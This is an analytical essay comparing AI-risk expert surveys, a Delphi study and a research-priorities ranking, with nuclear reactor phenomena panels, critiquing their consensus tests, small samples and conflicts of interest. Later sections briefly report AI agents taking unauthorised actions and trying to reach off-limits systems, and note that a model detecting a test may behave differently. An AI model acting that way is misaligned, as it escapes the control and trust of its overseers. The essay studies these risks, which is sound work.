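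The groups disagreed about what the exercises represent. Group A thought a model able to solve such hard problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B saw the exercises as isolated puzzles and thought real malware was harder to create, because it has to deal with many connected problems at once. Nuclear engineers face a similar question when they use a small test rig to predict how a full-sized reactor will behave. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that are closer to the real task, such as measuring how much better people do with an AI system than without one.

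The Delphi study's final ratings cannot show how far its experts agreed independently, because from the second round they saw charts of everyone's answers and the survey filled in their own earlier ones. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so it should be possible to study the spread of opinion behind each average, which PIRT panels have rarely made easy.

The study also tested for consensus in its ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. At least 90 per cent of ratings had to fall within one point of the median, and more than 60 per cent had to match it (or more than 50 per cent, according to the supplement). Experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference may come from the scale. A median of 5 out of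 5 requires about half the experts to have chosen 5, so these items are already close to meeting the second requirement, whereas an item can have a median of 3 even if hardly anyone chose 3.

The study set no test of consensus for severity, and the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was. The intervals in the table of top risks show how precisely the study measured the average, and individual experts' answers varied more widely than those intervals.

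### The missing knowledge rating

Neither ranking has a column for how well experts understand each item. The closest is tractability, but it measures what $10 million would achieve. O'Brien and colleagues list eight areas that respondents rated highly important but not tractable with that budget. Some, such as controlling access to models and securing the supply chain, are engineering problems that need a lot of money. Others, such as working out how a model reasons, are hard because researchers understand so little. A funder would need to treat these two kinds of problem differently, but both get a low tractability score.

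The Delphi study's percentages express uncertainty about the outcome, which is different from a lack of knowledge. Two experts might both give a risk a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, one after studying years of records and the other because they had no evidence. Saeri and colleagues point out that cybercrime has precedents that can partly anchor an estimate, while misalignment and the centralization of power have no historical rates.

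AI experts may rate poorly understood risks highly, as early nuclear panels did with poorly understood phenomena, because an unfamiliar danger is hard to rule out. This is only an inference, and the high ratings for dangerous capabilities could be entirely justified. But without a knowledge column, readers cannot tell how much of a rating comes from evidence of danger rather than lack of evidence.

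An AI panel could rate theory, data and tests separately. A single "knowledge" column would probably not be enough, since members of the gas-cooled reactor panel used a similar column to mean several things. If the risk were AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) exceeding their instructions, the AI panel would rate how well researchers can explain the behaviour, how many documented cases they have, and whether a test can reproduce it. A poor rating for tests would point to different work from a poor rating for theory.

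### Small numbers and interested experts

The research survey received 546 ratings, or about five for each area. The top-ranked area had only three ratings for importance, all of them 5, and four for tractability. If one of the three importance ratings had been a 4, the area would have fallen to third place, and a 3 would have dropped it from the top five. The high-burnup fuel votes had the same weakness.

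O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional because the sample was small, but they cite "strong expert consensus" as a reason to fund tests for dangerous capabilities, oversight of AI systems, and research on interactions between agents. Agreement among three or four people cannot establish a consensus across a field.

They also recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area, and respondents then chose the categories that matched their expertise. The people who rated an area therefore probably knew it, but many were rating the importance of their own work and the value of giving it another $10 million. Of the 53 respondents, 52 saw at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a strong signal for funders, but researchers who thought their field unimportant or hopeless would probably have left it. The nuclear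 panels had similar conflicts of interest, and nobody has measured their effect in either case.

Different people rated different areas, so the ranking may also partly reflect which raters score more generously. A future survey could ask every respondent to rate the same five areas outside their specialty, then use those ratings to adjust for how generously each respondent scores.

The Delphi study had many more experts per risk, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Some nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts. Only 9 of the 227 who gave their type of employer worked for a leading AI company. The panel assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to governance bodies and to developers of general-purpose AI, and a panel with more developers might have divided it differently.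 Developers know the most about unreleased systems, so including more of them would add useful knowledge but also a conflict of interest.

### Whether the ranks steer money

The research survey was meant to guide funding. O'Brien and colleagues worry that, without a ranking, funders will favour the most visible laboratories and the prevailing ideas. They list important but expensive problems separately, which is a sensible safeguard because multiplying importance by tractability would otherwise rank those problems low. There is no published evidence so far that a funder has followed the ranking.

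They left out any area with two or fewer ratings on either question, which could reinforce the cycle in which an untested phenomenon stays unranked and therefore untested. This rule avoids reporting an average of one or two opinions, but a neglected area has few specialists, so it is more likely to be left out of the results. They listed the excluded areas in an appendix and invited 45 more experts to fill gaps, which helps, but a funder who read only the ranking would not see those areas.

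The Delphi study is a less direct guide to spending because the experts did not rate how well particular remedies would work or what they would cost. A severe risk that nobody can reduce may deserve less research money than a moderate one with a cheap solution. MIT Sloan, the business school where some of the study's researchers work, nevertheless presents it to business leaders as a way to sort through the risks.

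Recent events may influence policy more than either ranking does. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes a US executive order that set up voluntary early government access to advanced models, after reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. The article argues that governments respond quickly to security threats but neglect fairness, jobs and the concentration of power. We can't tell from the order whether anyone used the Delphi ranks, because cyberattacks were also near the top of that list. Power centralization would be a better test of whether policymakers use the ranks, since the experts ranked it almost as high and it has caused no comparable alarm.

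### How accurate AI experts have been

Most of the evidence on AI experts' accuracy is about capability, and very little is about risk. Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

Experts may even err in the opposite direction when they estimate harm. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. An expert could underestimate how quickly AI will learn to program and still overestimate how many people it will kill, because harm also depends on what attackers want, how well defences work and how governments react. The accuracy of experts' capability forecasts is therefore weak evidence about the reliability of a panel's risk ratings.

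Saeri and colleagues say that their panel's judgements agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is too loose to support a 10 per cent threshold, because estimates of 10 per cent and 1 per cent would count as agreeing. They also describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10 per cent line.

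Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, says in the press release carried by GlobeNewswire that risks of this size would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That is true if the figures are roughly right, but these limits make that uncertain. Nuclear analysts base their accident frequencies partly on operating records, and even then the experts on pipe breaks differed by up to several orders of magnitude. The AI figures have much less evidence behind them, so they could be much too high or much too low. They are a good reason to investigate the risks urgently, but they do not establish that AI is a certain number of times more dangerous than a reactor.

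Surveys of what experts want governments to do are even harder to test for accuracy. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Their concern may be well founded, but no experiment could test whether a view about policy is accurate.

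### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which their agents had taken unauthorised actions. The ratings behind both rankings had been collected months earlier, so the incidents provide a rough check on them.

The research survey had ranked the oversight and monitoring of agents fourth, with nine ratings on each question, more than any other area in the top five. This now looks like good judgement. The Delphi study is harder to assess because unauthorised actions could fall under misalignment, dangerous capabilities or risks from groups of agents. Of these, only dangerous capabilities made the top five by severity. In IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, one participant worried that if 100 or 200 agents were linked together, "no one would know what was going on".

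Still, the incidents only weakly support the ranks. The survey's top five also included deception, cyberattacks and help with weapons, so many kinds of incident would have seemed to confirm it. The Delphi experts rated harm on a scale that ended at a million deaths, and the disclosed incidents were far less severe than that. They show that agents do exceed their authority, but not how much damage this could cause. Neither panel said in advance how often it expected such incidents, so no number of them could have proved it wrong, and the same is true of a "high" in a PIRT.

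Companies could fix this quite easily. Before testing a new model, they could ask a panel to estimate how many times in 1,000 runs the model's agents will try to reach an off-limits system, and then publish the panel's ranges beside the result.

### How reactors and AI systems differ

AI risks are in some respects harder to rank than reactor phenomena. A reactor obeys conservation laws, so a panel knows that the heat in the fuel has to go somewhere and can check whether its list accounts for it. AI panels have no similar way to check their lists of possible harms, which suggests that they will overlook more. AI risks can also change in response to safeguards and tests, which reactor physics does not. People who misuse AI change their methods when someone blocks them, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it.

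AI systems also change much faster than reactors. The models that SaferAI's pilot used as reference points came out in 2024, and more than half a year passed between the last Delphi round and publication. Members of the gas-cooled reactor panel disagreed about whether an unsettled design should lower their knowledge ratings, and AI experts face that problem all the time. A reactor table can stay useful for decades if the plant stays the same, but an AI ranking probably needs to name the kind of system it covers and a date by which someone should repeat it. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeated surveys to track how opinions change with the technology.

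Other differences make AI easier to test. Nuclear engineers mostly have to use scaled-down rigs, but an AI company can test the actual model it plans to release, often within days, and repeat the test after every change. If the tests are automated, the company may be able to check every low-ranked item instead of a sample. The cycle in which low ranks prevent tests should therefore be easier to break for AI than for reactors, provided that somebody has thought to list the phenomenon.

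Cheap tests cover only some of the listed risks, though. Researchers can measure whether a model writes malware or gives false information, but they cannot test a single model to find out whether AI will concentrate power or start a dangerous race, two of the five risks the Delphi panel rated most severe. For such risks, experts have even less evidence to check their judgement against than the nuclear panels did. Even for malware, the SaferAI groups disagreed about what a cheap test showed.

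The large number of AI experts is another advantage. Nuclear panels were small and shared members, whereas Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts. They could have split the experts at random into two panels that never saw each other's answers, then measured agreement between the panels with almost no extra work. Even environmental harm, with 34 experts, would have had about 17 in each panel.

Questions for checking experts' calibration should also be easier to find, because new models and test results appear every few months. But one unexpectedly strong model can raise the scores on many tests at once, so 20 questions about the same model may reveal little more than a handful of independent ones. A panel would do better to spread its questions over several models and several months, and to include some about incidents as well as test scores.
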